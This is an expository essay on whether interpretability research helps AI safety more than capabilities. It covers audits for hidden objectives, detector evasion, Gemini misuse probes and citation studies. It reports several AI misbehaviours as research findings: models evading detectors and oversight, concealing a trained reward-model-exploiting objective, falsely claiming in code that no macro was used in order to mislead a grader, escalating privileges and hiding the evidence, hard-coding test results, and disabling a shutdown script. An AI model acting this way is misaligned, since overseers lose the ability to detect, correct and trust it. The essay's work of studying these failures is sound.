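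A held-out check is a safety test that developers keep out of training. Many safety researchers want to use interpretability this way, in audits that look for deception in a finished model. Experiments have shown that models can learn to evade detectors when developers train against those detectors. A model that passes after such training may be safe, or it may only have learned to evade the test.

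Training against a detector can reduce the number of deceptive models and still make a developer more likely to release one. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of the deceptive ones and never flags an honest one. Of the models that pass, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2%, are deceptive. Now suppose the developer trains against the detector, which makes half of the deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade it. Every model now passes, and 5% are deceptive. But if a different tool can still catch 80% of the deceptive models, the share among models that pass both falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or 1.0%, and the training has helped.

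So a lot depends on whether another tool would keep working. McGrath proposes using some interpretability techniques for training and different ones for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, whereas a developer can run a slow, thorough inspection before release. For the inspection, he suggests AI agents that investigate models, and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. He concedes that all the tools may rely on some of the same assumptions about how networks represent things, which would limit how independent they can be. He also says any such scheme needs extensive testing before anyone uses it to train a frontier model.

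In February 2026, Nanda defended research on using interpretability during training. In 2023 he had worried that training on a model's internals might break interpretability techniques, and he still thinks it might. But he finds it odd to treat the whole area as forbidden, since he, Anthropic's fellows and other safety researchers have all worked on it. Some aims may be easier to specify through internals than through behaviour, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons and not only because it knows it is being tested. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently unless experiments reveal one.

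He worries more about retraining a probe as the model changes than about leaving it fixed. If the probe stays fixed throughout training, developers may still be able to train a new one on the finished model. Repeatedly retraining it puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe. He also guesses that using internals purely to improve capabilities, for example to make a model write tidier code, would damage audits less than using them to make the model safe.

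Nanda also questions how much there is to lose. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports as experimental. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones or activation oracles might still work.

One critic replied that internals differ from behaviour because they are the last thing developers can check. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still inspect its written reasoning, and if they train on that as well, they can inspect its activations. Once they train on the activations, they may have nothing left to inspect. Another critic expected that using a probe's output as a reward would do more harm than adjusting the model directly through the probe, because the model would learn to evade other probes too. Nanda's answer was to run the experiments.

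The limited evidence is mixed. Goodfire's reward probes still worked on the trained model. But when Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama towards refusing harmful requests during training, the same steering vector had less effect on the model afterwards. Computing a new vector from the trained model restored only part of the lost effect. The vector weakened less when they steered on the rejected answers instead, to counteract what the model was learning from the data. Neither experiment involved a model with an incentive to hide anything, which is the case held-out checks are meant for.

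Nanda's critics also doubted that labs would wait for better evidence. One predicted that if a method seemed to stop models from cheating on their tasks, labs would use it unless somebody had already proved it made the models harder to inspect. This critic thought the burden of proof should fall on the labs, and said some had trained on models' written reasoning before checking whether this made the reasoning less trustworthy. Nanda replied that demonstrating the damage would be easy and that he would probably ask a student to do it, but he thought it would be harder to show that the damaged tool had mattered. On the critic's account, though, even a quick experiment could come too late, because a lab can adopt a profitable method before anyone outside knows it exists.

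### Who would use these methods?

The danger is much smaller if frontier labs don't adopt any of this. Nanda would be surprised if they adopted it soon, because their training systems are highly optimized and awkward to change. Others in the discussion disagreed. A lab could run a probe on each response and add its score to the existing reward. One participant estimated this would take a few days to build. Nanda accepted that a fixed probe would be only fairly annoying to add, but still didn't expect labs to bother without a significant gain.

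Critics suspected that Goodfire intended to sell such methods to frontier labs, since they couldn't see how else a company with that valuation could make enough profit. McGrath answered that the labs would make terrible customers, because each would want exclusive rights. Any deal would therefore have to be enormous, and a lab asked to pay that much would have every reason to build the technology itself. He agreed with Nanda that training on internals was one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits. He said he would endorse training a frontier model this way only with a strong solution to the problem of held-out checks, and that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. One critic found this reassuring but pointed out that a frontier lab could buy the company.

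McGrath declined to rule out frontier labs as customers. He said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or techniques with a small, limited benefit to capabilities. His examples included reducing hallucinations and controlling what a model learns from preference data. By June 2026, Goodfire was building its methods for preference data into Silico, a platform it offers to people who train models.

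Neither Nanda nor his critics named a frontier lab that had trained a released model with any of these methods. Nanda did mention a similar method, the reward model, which labs have long used. Many reward models are language models with a simple scoring layer on top of their final activations, and he observed that such a layer is basically a probe. Among organizations that develop their own models, Ai2 has the best-documented involvement. It is a non-profit institute that publishes its data and training methods along with its Olmo models. Goodfire used Olmo's training pipeline to develop its predictions and to trace a known fault back to the data. This was a research test, not evidence that Ai2 has trained a released model this way.

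## What interpretability has contributed to safety

The more these audits can catch, the more a developer would lose by spoiling them. An auditor can question a model, read its written reasoning or watch it in simulated situations without access to its internals. Researchers call these methods black-box, and call methods that use a model's weights or activations white-box. Interpretability improves safety only if white-box methods catch something that black-box methods would miss, or do the same job with fewer resources.

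In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that black-box methods would usually outperform interpretability. Neel Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. The main hope was to catch deceptive models, which Segerie thought was out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a model that would seize power if given the chance might not be planning to do so while researchers inspect it. Segerie thought searching for dangerous features wouldn't help much either, because a feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognize them. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would have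 done so with ordinary prompting.

He had few experiments to go on. Since then, researchers have deliberately hidden objectives in models and measured which methods find them.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams try to find it. Three succeeded (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned its objective. Marks and colleagues first trained it on fake documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing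 so. The hidden objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, so an auditor had to discover more than individual biases like the one for chocolate.

Success depended heavily on access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders could help, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fake documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a way to search the training data.

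An auditor who has the data can search it directly. In a 2026 replay of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents only the data from the first stage of training. These agents often searched the data for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately. Adding a tool that read the model's activations didn't help them.

Black-box methods have also failed at such games. In one by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

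### Models that give themselves away

Testing on a single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught the behaviour through either demonstrations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

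The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box. Each used another model to write many varied prompts, then had the target continue raw text (58.0% success), write the user's next message (53.2%) or finish an answer the tool had started (51.6%). A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as a user.

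White-box tools helped the agent with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The tools raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. In one easy model, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the black-box tools raised that to 15.

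The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated at programming by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. A more capable agent might find more with the same tools. But narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, so objectives that arise on their own could be harder to find.

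Black-box tools may do well simply because the models explain themselves. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. For instance, a model might approve a risky action only when oversight was low and logging was off. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

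The researchers proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can add for an auditor that makes the best possible use of its evidence:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision once the auditor has the new input, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. If the explanation already fully reveals the decision, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005, a tool can add at most √0.0025, or five percentage points.

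When the models explained their decisions faithfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change in each part of the input would alter the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly showed what the model had read rather than what determined its decision.

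Two other studies suggest the same thing. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a black-box auditor found a planted bias more often in models that mentioned it more readily (correlation 0.79). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that someone reading activations can outperform someone reading the conversation only on facts that the conversation doesn't contain, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. White-box methods are therefore most valuable when a model conceals something well. But in AuditBench, these tools did worst on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

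### Turning activations into English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, have done better at the original game. Each consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The first model receives an activation vector h and writes a short description of it.
2. The second sees only the description and produces its best reconstruction of the vector, ĥ.
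3. Training rewards both models for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

A description can produce a good reconstruction only if it carries information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

In the replay of the 2025 game, agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs without seeing any training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

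This is the clearest win for a white-box method in these games, though the method still missed the objective more than four times in five. The scoring may also have favoured it. Anthropic's researchers had extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit when an auditor found that the model internally represented its own behaviour as reward-model bias, which chat alone can't reveal. Because the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the target, its weights also contain what the target learned about the fake Oxford study. Its descriptions might sometimes come from that knowledge instead of the activation. They would still help an auditor, but they wouldn't show what the target was thinking.

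The descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study even when the prompt had nothing to do with chocolate or doctors. This is weak evidence against the argument that a model's internals will look innocent until it has a chance to misbehave, since one of the prompts was "What is your hidden goal?" The results also depended on the layer, and descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

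*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal things the model represents but can't report. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone. A black-box method can therefore recover this information if a stronger model is available to read the text, but developers auditing their most capable model don't have a stronger one to use.

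Descriptions were less useful for explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether several ways of reading activations, including these descriptions, could predict if a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None did better than reading the conversation.

### Audits before release

In the August 2025 piece *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts wrote that he had no success story in safety. His main example was OpenAI's response to extreme flattery in GPT-4o. The problem showed up in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. As far as the public knew, nobody had identified a circuit or set of activations responsible for it. Potts said he would have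 felt convinced if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful part.

Anthropic's audits have since supplied better examples, including one in which interpretability corrected a safety measurement that behavioural testing had got wrong. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. More realistic tests might have revealed this too, but Google DeepMind's team thinks it will be very hard to keep building them.

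Another case is close to what Potts asked for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of Russian in its activations before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". They suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. A search for mismatched languages might have found them too, but the descriptions suggested what to search for. This was a real problem in a model under development, but it is at least as much a product defect as a safety risk.

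Examining a model's internals can also change how researchers interpret behaviour that looks dishonest. In a test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its internals referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features affect one another and the output. The graph showed that the model relied mainly on an answer it had worked out before using the calculator. The white-box analysis helped explain a problem that behavioural testing had already found.

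The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview was more worrying. During training, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of automated script, but it used one and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Anyone reading the code could see that the line was false, but the descriptions also suggested that the model meant it to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version also devised a way to gain unauthorized privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions characterized as an attempt to avoid detection. With Opus 4.8, researchers used the same method to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned, so someone reading those conversations would have had little reason to suspect it.

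It is harder to establish how often models privately suspect they are being tested. Descriptions indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive behaviour while coding, though Opus 4.6 never mentioned suspicion in the destructive-behaviour tests. The rate was below 1% in ordinary use of Anthropic's chat service. Suspicion in tests fell when researchers made them more realistic, and it responded as expected to steering. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way. The descriptions might be detecting that a question looks like a test, even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

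Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might also work. They prefer to read activations because the model could lie, or could work out the answer only when asked. But on a test involving blackmail, their method detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, because they sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

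Google DeepMind's team contributed to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro by reading transcripts from the model's training. In them, the model showed some awareness of being tested and seemed frustrated, writing "My trust in reality is fading". Because all of this was in the text, the team didn't need to examine the model's activations.

In its announcement, Anthropic says it used natural language autoencoders in the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it doesn't say that they led to any decision to release or withhold a model. It advises looking for recurring themes in the descriptions they produce and confirming them by other methods, because individual claims are often false. An investigator can reasonably work this way, but descriptions that need such confirmation are a poor sole basis for approving a model.

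### Detecting misuse in Gemini

The clearest practical contribution to safety comes from probes, a much simpler tool. Google runs them in public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the experiments that informed these probes. A developer can instead have a second language model read every request, but if that model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost of serving a request. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

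The first difficulty was that a simple probe can miss an attack in a long prompt because it scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose it flags anything above zero, and a prompt contains ten consecutive tokens about an attack that score 5 each, among 990 harmless tokens that score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so the probe misses the attack. In Google's tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the design the researchers selected missed 3%. That design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, which in this example is 5.

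They compared that probe with two Gemini models that read the requests as text. The overall error gives extra weight to false alarms, because real attacks are rare and a safeguard that keeps interrupting innocent users is impractical.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
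| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks missed when using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks missed when disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The probe was slightly less accurate overall than either text classifier, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. In the best arrangement, Flash classified the 8% of cases where the probe was least confident, and the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that pairing the probe with Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide.

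Probes can also rely on superficial patterns. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied heavily on trigger words and on the phrasing typical of instructions, and did badly once the researchers controlled for these patterns. Google's training data included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened, which should reduce this problem. Even so, the selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

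A language model trained to classify requests is a tougher comparison for probes than one that is only instructed to do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says such a classifier can learn more complicated distinctions than a probe on the same model, but is slower to develop and somewhat more expensive to run. So probes mainly make monitoring cheaper, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether it can afford to check every request.

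This is a better example of interpretability helping safety than anything Potts could cite in 2025, if he would count a probe as interpretability. He should, given the broad definition he applied to attention sinks and outliers. But a probe doesn't explain how Gemini processes a request, and Google's researchers didn't need that explanation.

### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had hoped for better results. The method worked on very large models, and new designs reduced reconstruction error, but after six months the team had learned little about whether these advances made the models easier to understand.

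The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Contrary to its prediction, a classifier built from a few understandable features generally handled unfamiliar data no better than an ordinary probe. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still considers them good at finding things nobody was looking for. The later audits were consistent with the team's more pessimistic findings, since sparse autoencoders gave little or no overall benefit in AuditBench, Pando and the replay of the 2025 game.

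In December 2025, the team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to task-driven projects, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. It said it changed direction because progress had been slow and because recent models had started to do things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks or behaving differently in tests. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

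In the team's study of shutdown resistance, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, and some models did so even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. Segerie's prediction that prompting would usually be enough held in this case. The team also no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

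The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time, but it lists serious obstacles. For example, sparse autoencoders still leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did.

Potts thinks that doing without deeper theories in AI would be like epidemiologists doing without genetics. Yet if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and models face more determined adversaries.

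One critic of the pragmatic approach cites natural language autoencoders as an example of how a method can improve a metric without adding to understanding. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular description, and the description may include thoughts that the activation doesn't contain. An invented account could be dangerous if the aim is to catch a model that hides its reasoning.

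Google DeepMind argues that researchers should also show that ambitious methods work on practical tasks, and they have done so to a small extent. In the rigged calculator case, researchers checked the descriptions against an attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features, so the older research helped verify a newer, less transparent tool.

Most of the safety benefits so far have come from probes, steering vectors and written descriptions, none of which requires a detailed account of how a network computes. The study of induction heads provided such an account for one mechanism, and within a year designers had used it to design new language models. Research that seeks such accounts could still prove worthwhile for safety if future models learn to conceal their intentions from every behavioural test, but for now there is better evidence that it helps people design models than that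 it helps them catch dangerous ones.

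## Measuring the split with citations, surveys and benchmarks

People cite cases like H3 or Google's probes because somebody noticed that they worked. A list of such cases leaves out the papers that led nowhere, so it can't show how often interpretability research leads to a gain of either kind. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) took a more systematic approach to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two of its leading conferences, plus the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, for a network of 185,384 papers.

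They defined "interpretability and analysis" as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. This is much broader than mechanistic interpretability and includes studies of model errors that don't involve examining activations.

### Who cites interpretability research

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited them more often than papers on other topics did, as one would expect if people were using interpretability to build better or cheaper models. But interpretability did not stand out from other subfields in how much outsiders cited it. The researchers also had to use a classifier to guess the subfield of papers from other venues, based on their titles and abstracts. It was 78% and 88% accurate at recognizing interpretability papers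 on two test sets.

Interpretability papers were also popular. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Interpretability ranked second among subfields, after large language models, on a measure of how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. Papers with high scores connect parts of the field that would otherwise have little contact.

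A citation doesn't show that anybody used the finding. Researchers often cite a paper out of courtesy or to show that they know the literature, and Mosbach and colleagues found that people cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background. Suppose 100 capabilities papers and 20 safety papers cite a finding about attention, but only 3 of the capabilities papers and 10 of the safety papers use it. Citations would favour capabilities by five to one, even though more than three times as many safety papers used the finding. Someone who follows plex's advice and asks "Who will cite my work?" could therefore misjudge which field will use it more.

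To get closer to actual use, the researchers used Semantic Scholar, a search engine that automatically marks some citations as highly influential. They read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that cited one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers and had that citation marked as highly influential. Over a third proposed new methods. Some of these methods used examples in prompts, based on an analysis of why such examples help. Others reduced social bias in models, drawing on datasets that measure stereotypes. The prompting methods are capability gains and the bias methods are closer to safety, but in both cases the cited research studied behaviour and didn't explain any internal computation.

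Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which were mostly popular models, methods and datasets. For 28 of them, Semantic Scholar marked no interpretability paper as a major influence. They conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

That conclusion may not carry over to mechanistic interpretability. The study started from papers at two NLP conferences and left out the main machine-learning conferences, forums such as LessWrong, and AI companies' blogs, where people publish much of the mechanistic work. Anthropic published its induction-heads paper on its own website, for example, so the starting set didn't include it.

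### What researchers say about its influence

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these outsiders, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work.

Most respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it gave it less credit than others did. They may know the field better, or they may have been thinking of the average paper while outsiders had read only the famous ones. If a few findings account for most of the effect on capabilities, the famous papers may be the more relevant sample.

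The survey covered interpretability's importance and use, but not how its benefits divide between capabilities and safety. Its most relevant question was about interpretability's importance to five areas of research. Respondents often called it very important for work on bias (72%) and reasoning (63%). Bias is closer to safety and reasoning is closer to capabilities, so these answers don't clearly favour either. Interpretability mattered least for the engineering of large language models, where 31% called it unimportant and 47% only somewhat important. Engineers are best placed to turn a finding into a stronger model, so the low rating for their work is some evidence against large capability gains from interpretability up to 2024.

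Half of the respondents said interpretability matters because it can improve models' capabilities, while 59% mentioned making models more trustworthy and 90% mentioned understanding what models can and can't do. Respondents may value the research for benefits it hasn't yet delivered. Practical usefulness and improvements to models were among the most common answers to a question about what interpretability research lacked. Mosbach and colleagues therefore urge the field to produce more work that people can act on, including work that makes models more efficient. They count capability gains as successes, and such gains may be more common by the next survey if researchers take their advice.

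Most respondents were academics. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. A survey to measure capabilities externalities would have to reach the engineers who train frontier models. They could name a change they made because of an interpretability result and estimate how soon they would have made it anyway. Safety teams could do the same for their safeguards.

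### Scoring a method before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a test that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Researchers measure how much their method improves a safety score and how it affects scores that tend to track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. A method passes most clearly if it improves the safety score and leaves the others unchanged.

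Here is how the test would work for two methods, with invented scores out of 100:

| | Safety score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 70 |
| With method A | 70 | 70 |
| With method B | 75 | 76 |

Method B produces the safer model, but some of its safety gain might come only from greater capability. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with two extra points of safety. A model with a capability score of 76 would normally score 60 + 2 × 6 = 72 for safety. Method B scores 3 points above that, while method A scores 10 points above its expected 60. If other developers are about to reach a capability score of 76 anyway, method A contributes more to safety.

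Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to be better at this. A researcher who improves accuracy will therefore also improve anomaly detection, without making the model any safer than ordinary progress would have. Other methods improve anomaly detection with little effect on accuracy.

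They sum up the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio", which would be misleading if calculated literally. Method A's ratio is 10 divided by 0, or infinite. A method that raised safety by one point and left capability unchanged would also have an infinite ratio, so it would rank above method B even though it adds less safety than B's 3 points above the trend. Reporting the two changes separately is more informative.

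The result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. For example, Goodfire used interpretability to correct the Dolci preference data. The right baseline for judging what interpretability added is a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way, not the model before that training.

A bigger limitation is that much interpretability research doesn't produce a method anyone can score. A probe that monitors Gemini doesn't change the model's weights, so by design it has no effect on benchmark scores. The induction-heads study mainly explained how models work. It affected capabilities later, when other people read it and designed H3 and Hyena, and no test of Anthropic's own models in 2022 could have measured that. The before-and-after test suits research like Goodfire's, which uses internals in training. It can't measure the ideas readers get from a paper, or the time a better debugging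 tool saves an engineer.

### When a safety score follows capability

Ren and colleagues asked which safety scores would improve without any safety research. Developers who choose such a score can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capability score:

1. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
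2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of all the variation in the results.
3. They used this combination to score every model. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for instance, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

They then compared the models' order on this scale with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation, when no models tie, is:

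1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose four models rank first to fourth on capability, and the top two swap places on safety. The squared rank differences (d²) sum to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. The researchers call anything below 40% low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

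| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 77.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
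| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the question | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. BBQ's creators included clear questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind have reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably separate safety from capabilities benchmarks by argument, and want creators of new safety benchmarks to publish how closely scores correlate with general capabilities.

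A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The figures also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and developers could reverse the sycophancy result by training their strongest models not to flatter users.

These correlations concern benchmarks, so they don't measure how much interpretability helps either side. They do suggest checking whether a stronger AI auditor, with no special tools, finds more hidden objectives in the auditing games that researchers now use to compare interpretability tools. If it does, success partly measures the auditor's capability. A team that introduces a new tool and upgrades its auditor at the same time could then credit interpretability with an improvement that came from the upgrade. AuditBench avoids this by giving the same auditor different sets of tools.

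### The claim of almost no externalities

In *Request*, Nate Soares (2023) asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but he exempted alignment researchers who do so reluctantly, as a side effect of their work. One reader replied that alignment and capabilities research can't be cleanly separated, because good interpretability tools would be debugging tools, and engineers in fields such as computer graphics progress much faster with such tools.

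Another participant, whose argument closely follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's, asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (roughly, interpretability research) had decisively influenced. This participant said the field had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and that researchers should use measured scores rather than their own intuitions to judge which research is entangled with capabilities.

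Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, had taken much the same view in a survey of safety research areas. They thought that insights from transparency research had not helped anyone improve models. They left out studies of how performance improves with scale, but acknowledged that a broader definition of transparency might include them and that such studies could advance capabilities. They also criticized the field for failing at its own goals, such as finding functions that another person had planted in a network. This makes the lack of capabilities gains less reassuring, because tools that couldn't yet find what safety researchers were looking for were unlikely to be much use to capabilities researchers either.

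Chris Olah, who later led Anthropic's interpretability research, had earlier given a more specific reason for optimism. He thought that designing models from an understanding of their internals was far behind the competing approaches, ordinary machine learning and automated searches for better architectures. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up capabilities, and said he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be speeding them up. His best example of a capability success was research on checkerboard artifacts, grid-like patterns that some neural networks leave in the images they generate. He found it striking that this success had little to do with raising scores on a traditional benchmark. The before-and-after test could therefore have missed it.

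Participants in the 2023 discussion offered Hyena as a counterexample, provided it performed as well as its paper claimed. Later experiments showed that it performed worse than attention. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites a better counterexample from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus's method led them to a state-of-the-art image classifier.

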